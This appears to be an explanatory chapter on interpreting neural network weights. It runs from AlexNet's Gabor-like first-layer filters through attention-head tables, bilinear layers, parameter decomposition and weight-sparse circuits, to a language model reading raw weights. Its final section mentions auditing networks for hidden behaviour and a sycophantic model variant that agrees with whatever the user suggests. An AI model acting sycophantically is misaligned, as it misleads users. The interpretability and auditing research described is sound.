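The best-known picture of first-layer weights comes from AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. AlexNet learned from about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, each with 363 weights. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes the filters as detectors of edges and stripes at various angles and of blobs of contrasting colours. Nobody programmed these patterns. They emerged as the network was trained only to classify photographs correctly.

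The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula, written here with L for the wavelength:

G(x, y) = A exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) cos((2π/L)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ).

The exponential factor makes the pattern fade, and σ controls how quickly. The cosine produces the stripes, with θ setting their angle and L the distance between them. A is the overall strength. The phase φ shifts the wave relative to the centre, which determines whether the filter detects a line or an edge. With A = 1, σ = 2, L = 8 and θ = 0, the middle row of the filter is as follows.

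| x | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| φ = π/2 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.61 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0 |

With φ = 0, the filter responds to a bright line with darkness on both sides. With φ = π/2, it responds to an edge. If the pixels are 0 up to the centre and 1 to the right of it, the weighted sum is 0.62 + 0.61 + 0.23 = 1.46. A uniform row gives 0. An edge with the bright side on the left gives −1.46, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs a filter of the opposite sign to detect it. Trained networks tend to have Gabor filters in such pairs, as the example network does.

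Gabor functions are also a standard model of simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) describes a simple cell as a linear filter, usually similar to a Gabor function, followed by a threshold such as ReLU. A first-layer unit performs the same calculation. Complex cells, another type in the same area, also prefer a particular angle and stripe width but depend less on where the light and dark parts fall. The example network's output is like a small-scale complex cell, since it responds to an edge whichever side is brighter.

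The resemblance extends to colour. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports that AlexNet's first-layer colour units are broadly tuned to two directions in colour space, much like colour-sensitive cells in primates. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) placed a single extra filter before a network's first layer, by analogy with the relay station between the eye and the cortex. After training on small greyscale photographs, this filter was round, with its strongest weight in the centre, and had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard model of the relay cells. The filters in the next layer were close to Gabor functions.

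The evidence supports the claim that two systems exposed to natural scenes can end up with similar early filters, but not that the networks have discovered how brains see. Gabor functions also simplify the biology, since Walker and colleagues found neurons in mice that preferred more complex shapes.

### Repairing a network by looking at its filters

Pictures of the first layer have helped researchers to improve networks. For *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus trained a network similar to AlexNet and looked at its filters during training. A few filters dominated the rest. The researchers dealt with this by limiting the root mean square of each filter's weights, a measure of their typical size, to 0.1. A filter with the weights 0.3 and −0.4, for instance, has a root mean square of

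√((0.09 + 0.16) / 2) ≈ 0.35,

so they would multiply both weights by about 0.28. The pattern stays the same and only its strength changes. A picture that rescaled each filter separately would have hidden this problem completely.

AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very broad and very fine patterns but little in between, and some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of the second layer by projecting activations back onto pixels. These pictures showed aliasing, in which a fine pattern appears as a coarse one.

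Aliasing arises because AlexNet moves its first-layer filters four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. Suppose an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. The filter samples them at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which are positions 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 within the stripes' cycle. The samples take 20 pixels to pass through one cycle, as they would for stripes four times as wide. A stride of 2 would place the samples close enough together to distinguish the two patterns.

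Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels. The new filters were more distinct, and fewer were dead. Their replication of AlexNet left the right class out of its five best guesses for 18.1 per cent of validation images, and the modified network did so for 16.5 per cent. This supports the diagnosis, but they changed the filter size and the stride together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

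### Small filters, patches and tokens

Many later networks use first-layer filters of only 3 × 3 pixels. Each filter has 27 weights, and its picture is nine coloured squares. The picture can show a step from light to dark or a contrast between colours, but it is too narrow for a wave like the one in the Gabor row above, where roughly one wave took nine pixels. If such a network detects longer stripes or smooth curves, it has to do so in later layers.

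Vision transformers also have first-layer weights that multiply pixels. They apply the same filters to every patch of the image, often 16 × 16 pixels. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) points out that a unit at this stage can capture only local information from one patch. Its filter can be drawn like AlexNet's, but there are hundreds of filters, so researchers often draw a summary instead. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. These look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch, but each combines many filters and may not resemble any single one.

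In a language model, the first layer is a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. A drawing of one of these lists would look like arbitrary stripes, because the weights don't multiply pixels and neighbouring numbers have no special connection. Comparing whole embeddings is more informative. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* gives an example from vision, using a network that divides an image into patches and learns an embedding for each patch's position. Patches that are close together in the image have similar position embeddings, and so do patches in the same row or column. The network learned this two-dimensional layout from data, and it is visible only when the embeddings are compared.

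### Do tidy filters show that a network has learned about objects?

*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) tested a plausible explanation of why AlexNet's filters, which emerged from training on object recognition, would be good for that task, and found that it fails. According to this explanation, the finest details in a photograph are often noise and the broadest variations often come from the lighting, so a network that recognises objects should concentrate on patterns of intermediate width.

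To compare whole layers, they needed a measure that ignores the order of the filters. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns, or components, that account for most of the variation among image patches. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the strongest components are broad areas of light and dark and the weakest are fine detail. If uᵢ is component i, and w₁ to w_K are the layer's K filters, the energy profile eᵢ is given by

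eᵢ² = (1/K) × [(w₁·uᵢ)² + … + (w_K·uᵢ)²],

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The profile shows how sensitive the layer as a whole is to each component. An analogous formula, with the image patches in place of the filters, gives λᵢ, the strength of component i in the data.

For the four inputs in the example network's table, the components are u₁ = (0.71, 0.71), the shared brightness of the two pixels, and u₂ = (0.71, −0.71), the difference between them. Their strengths are 0.87 and 0.5. The filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a dot product of 0 with u₁ and ±1.41 with u₂, so the network's energy profile is (0, 1.41). In the other function that fits the table, both filters are (1, 1) and the profile is (1.41, 0), so in this tiny case two networks that do the same task perfectly have opposite profiles.

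Large networks were much more consistent. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11 networks on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on celebrity photographs (CelebA). The table gives the correlations between the profiles.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18, a different design | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
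| Real labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained network and its starting weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

All the trained networks were most sensitive to patterns of intermediate width, as the explanation from object recognition predicts, including those trained on random labels, where one picture of a cat might be labelled a ship and the next a frog. A network trained this way can memorise its images but can't learn what a cat looks like. If its first-layer profile is still nearly the same as the others', the profile isn't evidence that a network has learned what cats look like.

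In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss gave networks random first-layer filters and kept them fixed during training. Deep networks performed almost as well as when the first layer was trained, on both training and validation images. The later layers evidently compensated. Mid-frequency filters are therefore not necessary for recognising objects, and training to reduce error does little to favour them.

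### How image statistics and gradient descent produce the profile

To find out where the consistency comes from, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer without ReLU and averages the results over all positions in the image. They assumed that the patches within an image are uncorrelated with each other and that the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components. Apart from a constant and a small random term left over from the starting weights, the profile after t steps of gradient descent is then

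e = (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ,

where η is the step size.

The formula follows from how training changes the average filter along one component. The filter's best value along that component is b/λ², where b measures how strongly the component varies with the training labels. Each step closes a fraction ηλ² of the remaining gap between the filter and this value. If ηλ² is 0.5, half the gap remains after one step and a quarter after two. After t steps, training has closed a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ of the original gap.

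Even if the labels have no real connection with the component, coincidences in a finite dataset leave a small correlation b, whose typical size is proportional to λ. The target b/λ² is then proportional to 1/λ, which gives the formula. Since the labels contribute only these coincidences, random labels work just as well as real ones.

With η = 0.005, the formula gives the following sensitivities to a strong, a medium and a weak component.

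| Steps | λ = 10 (broad) | λ = 1 (intermediate) | λ = 0.1 (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

For the broad component, ηλ² is 0.5, so after 100 steps (1 − 0.5)¹⁰⁰ is practically 0 and the sensitivity is 1/10. For the intermediate component, 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61, which gives a sensitivity of 0.39. The fine component has moved only 0.5 per cent of the way to its target, so its sensitivity is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. Sensitivity is highest for the intermediate component because the broad component has already reached its target, which is small, and the fine one has barely started to change.

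With unlimited training, the layer's sensitivity to each component would be 1/λ, where λ is the component's strength in the images. A component's strength in the layer's output is the product of the two, so every component would have a strength of 1. Making the components equally strong is called whitening. It removes the correlation between neighbouring positions, so each output repeats less of the information in its neighbours. After 100 steps, the products are 1.0, 0.39 and 0.005, so only the strongest component has reached a strength of 1.

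Real networks have many layers and use ReLU, but the formula still matched their profiles closely, with correlations of 0.90 for networks trained on ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA. Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that fitted best, which makes a good match easier, but the correlation for untrained networks was still only 0.1. They also checked whether the first layer whitens its input. Pixels ten positions apart had a correlation above 0.5, and so did the outputs of random filters. For the outputs of learned filters, the correlation was about 0.2.

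In their most convincing test, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much of one chosen component they contained, divided them into ten equal groups and used the groups as classes. With labels that depended on a component, the similarity between profiles from real and random labels largely disappeared. When they instead strengthened a component in every image without linking it to the classes, the formula still predicted the profile. So labels can shape the first layer, but ordinary object classes hardly do because they have almost no correlation with any single component.

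### What the energy profile leaves out

The formula explains why networks favour intermediate widths but not why their filters look like Gabor functions, because very different sets of filters can have the same profile. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each copy one pixel, while (0.71, 0.71) measures the brightness two pixels share and (0.71, −0.71) detects an edge between them. Both sets have the profile (0.71, 0.71) for the example data.

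Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, connect the missing part to aspects of the data that correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture. Principal component analysis uses only these correlations, and on photographs it finds waves that extend across the whole patch. Independent component analysis instead searches for filters whose output distribution is as far as possible from a bell curve, and finds localised filters similar to AlexNet's. Edge detectors fit this criterion because their output is near zero on most patches and large on a few.

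One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is calculated by scaling the output to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, averaging its fourth power, and subtracting 3. A bell curve scores 0. An output that is 0 in 90 per cent of cases and ±3.16 in the rest scores 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. Ricci and colleagues tracked this measure in the first layers of three networks during training on ImageNet. It stayed close to 0 at first and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, Gabor filters began to form during the same period.

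Kurtosis cannot be the whole explanation, although the timing is suggestive. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives how a single ReLU unit learns from artificial data that share some properties with photographs. Localised filters emerged without any explicit reward for efficient or sparse activity. They did not emerge from bell-curve data or, as the theory predicted, from some data with high kurtosis. It is still partly open which deviations from a bell curve matter and how strongly they act in a full-sized network.

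*Why Convolutional Networks Learn* (2020) proposes instead that the mathematical structure of convolutional networks constrains them to learn filters for stripes at particular angles. Image statistics and network structure may both contribute. Neither explanation requires the network to have learned anything about objects.

Other recent results suggest that the training goal can still visibly affect the first-layer filters. Kihara and colleagues trained a network to recognise ImageNet pictures from the signals of an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. They then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary colour photographs, using the first network's predictions instead of the usual labels. This ResNet-34 had filters with smooth patches, colour contrasts and Gabor-like stripes, while those of an ordinary ResNet-34 were noisy. It also relied more on shape and less on colour. Yet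 the network with the tidier filters was less accurate, classifying 53.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, compared with 73.9 per cent for the ordinary network.

This does not directly contradict Chowers and Weiss, because Kihara and colleagues did not measure energy profiles. Predictions based on brightness changes may also depend on particular patch components in a way that ordinary labels do not. Nordström et al. (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, likewise note that the patch filters of vision transformers trained with DINOv2 look different from those trained with DeiT III. Only DeiT III uses labels, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the difference.

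The first layer can also affect more than accuracy. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced up to three early layers with Gabor filters whose angles were fixed but whose widths, wavelengths and other settings were learned. The networks remained about as accurate on ordinary images and became more resistant to adversarial examples. A frozen random layer that leaves accuracy unchanged could therefore alter how a network behaves on unusual inputs.

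### Using the picture as a check on training

A first-layer picture is most useful for finding faults. If filters of 7 × 7 pixels or larger still look like their random starting weights after many thousands of steps, the network may need more training, or the training signal may not be reaching the first layer properly. The picture also shows blank or dominant filters and gaps in the range of stripe widths, if it uses the same scale for every filter. But noisy filters are only a reason to look further, since the ordinary ResNet-34 had them and was much more accurate than its counterpart with cleaner filters.

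The picture also reflects the training data. In the experiment that strengthened one component in every image, the first layer's profile changed with the images. Nothing in a training set of only grey photographs would lead a network to develop colour contrasts. If the training images contain repeated stripes or compression artefacts, the network could develop filters for them. An unexpected pattern in the first layer may therefore point to something in the data that nobody had noticed.

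How the network uses its filters depends on later weights. If the example network's output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −1), its output becomes h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₂ for every input. The two edge detectors stay the same, so the first-layer picture does too. But on the input (0, 1), the original network outputs 1 and the altered one outputs −1, so the altered network no longer computes "exactly one of the two".

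## Can the weights of deeper layers be read?

Explaining what a network computes also requires its later weights, which a picture of the first layer leaves out. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting these weights to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which contains every instruction but no description of what the variables stand for.

### Four obstacles

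A weight in a deeper layer connects two hidden units, and often nobody knows what either unit responds to. A weight of 0.8 then means only that one unknown quantity raises another.

The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the example network, together with their weights, leaves y = |x₁ − x₂| unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all giving the same function. Comparing two networks weight by weight therefore makes little sense. If we average the example network with its swapped copy, the weights into h₁ become the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is (0, 0). The same happens to h₂, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input, although both originals compute the same function. With ReLU, even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary, because doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

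A third difficulty is that the nonlinearity determines which weights affect the output for a given input. On (1, 0), h₂ is 0, so its output weight has no effect, and the same is true of h₁ on (0, 1).

Superposition, where it occurs, adds a fourth. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if two layers store features in superposition, the connections between those features have to share weights too. Take the three features from the first section, which two units store in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the next layer copies each feature by reading along the same direction. The link between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for a feature and its own copy but about −0.5 for any two different features. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns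 them into 1, 0 and 0, so the copying works. But six of the nine links appear to make the features suppress each other. Olah and colleagues call such links interference weights. They do nothing useful and arise because there are fewer units than features.

Mixing features in a unit isn't enough to cause this problem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a unit can respond to several features simply because their directions are tilted relative to the units. For example, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each involve both units, but they don't interfere because their dot product is 0.

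### Labelled connections and expanded weights

Voss and colleagues deal with the first obstacle by labelling each channel with a synthesised picture of it. In a convolutional network, the weights that connect one channel to a channel in the next layer form a small grid, which they draw beside these pictures. A channel has too many inputs to show them all, so they usually pick those with the largest weights.

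Voss and colleagues also synthesised a single picture for all the weights at each position of a filter. For a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cars, the pictures showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The weights thus show how the parts are arranged, which a label such as "car" leaves out. However, the names are only as reliable as the pictures, and the human tests in the fourth section give reason for caution. Voss and colleagues also don't know how much the many small weights they leave out contribute to the computation.

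A connection often runs through several layers. To summarise it, Voss and colleagues compute "expanded weights" by multiplying the weights of successive layers together, ignoring the nonlinearities or replacing them with linear functions. This also removes the problem of unit order, since the product adds up the contributions of all the units in between. For example, one GoogLeNet unit that detects black-and-white centres combines many units that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights show that their joint effect is to detect an absence of colour in the centre.

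In the example network the same calculation goes wrong. The expanded weights from the inputs to y are

1 × (1, −1) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (0, 0),

which suggests that y ignores both inputs. In fact it depends on nothing else. The product leaves out the ReLU, so it adds up two effects, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), that never occur together.

Voss and colleagues found a case of this in GoogLeNet. Some of its units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. These units combine units for "fine on the left" with units for "fine on the right", so the expanded weights cancel out and the boundary detectors seem indifferent to fine texture, although it excites them in some places and inhibits them in others. The gradient for particular images would reveal both effects, but the result would depend on which images the researcher tried.

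### Attention heads as two tables

Transformers keep a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to these lists. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. If xᵢ is the current token's list and xⱼ an earlier token's, the head calculates the score

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

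A softmax turns the scores for all earlier tokens into shares. For each earlier token j, the head then adds W_O W_V xⱼ, multiplied by that token's share, to the current token's list.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on the fact that the matrices act only in these pairs. Individually, W_Q and W_K are as arbitrary as the order of hidden units, because rotating both in the same way changes neither their product nor any attention score. In a model whose only layer is an attention layer, the products can be multiplied out into tables over the vocabulary. The query-key table shows how strongly each token draws on each earlier token, and the output-value table shows how an earlier token, once the head draws on it, changes the score of every possible next token.

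A person can understand the entries in both tables. Most of the heads turned out to copy, making a token more likely to appear again. Elhage and colleagues tested for this with eigenvectors, which are directions that a matrix only stretches or flips. A positive stretching factor, or eigenvalue, means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, which is not conclusive, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying.

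The tables also exposed a type of mistake. After "keep", one head can make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely. But the query-key table only links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the output-value table only links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. Suppose the head gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at", and that full attention to "keep" would raise the score of "mind" by 3 and of "bay" by 2. The head then raises the score of "bay" by 1.6 after "in" and of "mind" by 1.5 after "at".

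| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head then also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and its weights cannot prevent this. Other parts of the model may correct the error. Elhage and colleagues found many such cases by reading the tables.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can read the whole of even this tiny model. The method also leaves out the layers of ordinary units that alternate with attention layers in most language models. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with those layers, because the nonlinearity between their weight matrices prevents the matrices from simply being multiplied together.

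### Replacing the nonlinearity

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the network instead. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no ReLU. Every output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which we can write as xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors vᵢ of Q, with eigenvalues λᵢ, break this down exactly:

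xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

One such unit can replace the example network. If both of its weighted sums are x₁ − x₂, it outputs (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows of the table. Its matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The eigenvectors are (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of 2, and (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0. So the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, and squaring removes the sign of that difference. Here the weights alone give the right answer, whereas the expanded weights of the ReLU network gave (0, 0).

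Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and drew the eigenvectors as images. For each digit, the strongest positive eigenvector resembled a typical example or a characteristic stroke. Two of the strongest for the digit 5 detected its horizontal top bar at different heights. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Networks of the same size with different random starting weights had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors picked out a few stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting that the researchers could see without running any test images.

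They also tried a task whose answer they knew, in which a network had to output "true" for images that resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A single eigenvector contained the whole rule, because squaring an image's match with the eigenvector gives the same result for the picture and its negative. A single run of activation maximisation would have found at most one of these two images.

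Language models with bilinear layers predict text as well as those with the usual alternatives when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. But the method can't be applied to a network that already has another kind of layer. It also describes only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, which a single set of eigenvectors cannot describe. For a language model, Pearce and colleagues therefore analysed how one layer builds its output features from its input features. They found a small group of weights that reverses the predicted sentiment after "not".

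### Links between learned features

For networks with ordinary layers, researchers can train a transcoder, a wide layer that approximates one of the network's layers but has few features active at a time. Each feature has one list of weights for reading the layer's input and another for writing to its output. The dot product of an earlier feature's writing weights with a later feature's reading weights measures the direct link between them and is the same for every input.

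Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these links to describe features without a collection of example texts. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens and earlier features whose links to a feature are far stronger than the rest. It collects the tokens these suggest, runs each one through the model on its own, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

This last step turned out to be essential. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct links to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest links to earlier features is genuine, but nothing in the weights distinguishes that link from the useless ones. The earlier feature also responds to "all" and contributes strongly when the model reads "The team completed all".

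The check can also fail in the other direction. Another feature responds to code that draws charts. It has a strong link from an earlier feature for words such as "plots", but the word "plots" alone does not activate it. The link may matter in the middle of a program, but the weights cannot show whether it does.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of the features it examined in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Language models rated how clearly these descriptions expressed the concept, and scored them about the same as or higher than descriptions based on example texts. The WeightLens descriptions did worse on whether the feature responds only to what the description mentions. Most of the features without a description depend on context, and these were also hard to describe from example texts.

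### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network's weights into better parts than units and layers. Two methods from 2025, Attribution-based and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, introduced the approach, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete language model. The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one combination of inputs and writes to one combination of outputs. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for any particular input.

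The first layer of the example network can be written as the sum of two pieces. Piece A reads x₁ − x₂ and writes to h₁, while piece B reads x₂ − x₁ and writes to h₂. Deleting B changes nothing on the input (1, 0), and deleting A changes nothing on (0, 1), so the split separates the two cases that the expanded weights merged. This decomposition is not unique, however, because a single piece that reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂ gives the same matrix. With either decomposition, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) need one piece each and the other two inputs need none.

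Deleting several pieces at once can hide the effect of each one. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output, deleting both has no effect, but deleting only one changes the output by 5. Pieces should therefore count as unnecessary for an input only if they can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones, which is a harder test.

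They applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had a recognisable role. In the attention layers these roles were usually spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only fragments. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" together with a form of "to be". As a further test, the researchers edited by hand the pieces involved in predicting words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

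A model of this size is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. They link each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, partly to narrow down the many possible decompositions. This makes the method more practical, but the resulting explanation of the weights also depends on how well those features were chosen.

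### Training a network with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many units.

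The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. In an early layer, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The components in the circuit have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections are not used for this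 task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They regard this result as preliminary.

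A small circuit is not necessarily a correct explanation either. In a 2026 replication, Drori found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be easy to interpret and still misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

In July 2026 a different test asked about single weights. For Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a weight counts as interpretable if a short rule can predict when it matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for these places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

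recovery = 1 − (error with partial repair − original error) / (error without the weight − original error).

Suppose the original error is 2.30 and rises to 2.34 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.31, the recovery is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75, which is just enough to pass. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must reverse no more than a quarter of the increase in error. The rule may also apply to at most half of the text, since a rule that always applies would get a perfect recovery without explaining anything.

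The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed on one new sample of text, and the share that passed reliably over ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of the same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights were reliable. But at least 85 per cent of the surviving weights failed the stricter test. Some of these may have a role that the rules cannot express, because nearly all the rules refer only to a word and its immediate neighbours. The test also covers only when a weight matters, so even if every weight in the quotation-mark circuit passed, we would still not know how the circuit works.

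### Do weights describe behaviour on every input?

The main argument for reading weights is that they apply to all inputs, whereas activations describe only the inputs someone has tried. For instance, the weights of Freedman's two functions are enough to tell them apart, but the four rows of the table are not.

Gao and colleagues give a more realistic example, a circuit that determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers concluded that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the sparse model choose wrongly by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before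 the list. Ordinary test data might never have revealed either error.

Most networks are not as tidy as this one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a dense model with a single layer and 2.9 million parameters. They calculated the direct links between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and possible next tokens, about 331 million in all. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" to a next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because other contributions outweigh this link, its effect on the model's predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most effective links from the same token, and that small effect makes the predictions worse.

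Large weights can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest links lead to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, as expected. But the size of a weight does not show whether it is informative or misleading. To tell the two apart, Turner and colleagues measured how much each link changed the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70 per cent of links with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing links by size raised it far more. But many of the remaining links are useful, and the researchers estimate that tens of millions would still need interpreting in this one-layer model.

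So the claim about all inputs holds for the complete set of weights, which determines the output for any input, but not for a selection of the strongest ones. Choosing the weights worth reading requires data, and the choice is reliable only for inputs similar to those data. This matters most for unusual inputs, which are the main reason to prefer weights. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when studying what a model has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. If that is right, a link that never matters on ordinary text could still matter on text written to mislead the model.

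## Can a language model tell what a network learned from its raw weights?

People cannot read tens of millions of connections, but a language model can take in thousands of weights as text and answer questions about them in plain English. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that GPT-6 Astra could do this without special training. If such answers were reliable, an auditor could look for hidden behaviour in a network without knowing which inputs to try. However, it is hard to tell whether an answer comes from the weights or from what the language model had already learned about popular games and datasets.

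### Four games and three shapes

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes experiments in which Takehi and colleagues printed the weights of four small game-playing networks as rows of numbers and asked Astra which game each one played. Without tools or a list of candidates, Astra correctly named Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also worked out which of three small diffusion models drew circles, which squares and which triangles. It failed at the harder task of identifying which of two versions of a small language model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Given only the weights, Astra picked the wrong version in all four attempts. It succeeded once it could also see which words the models' attention heads drew on.

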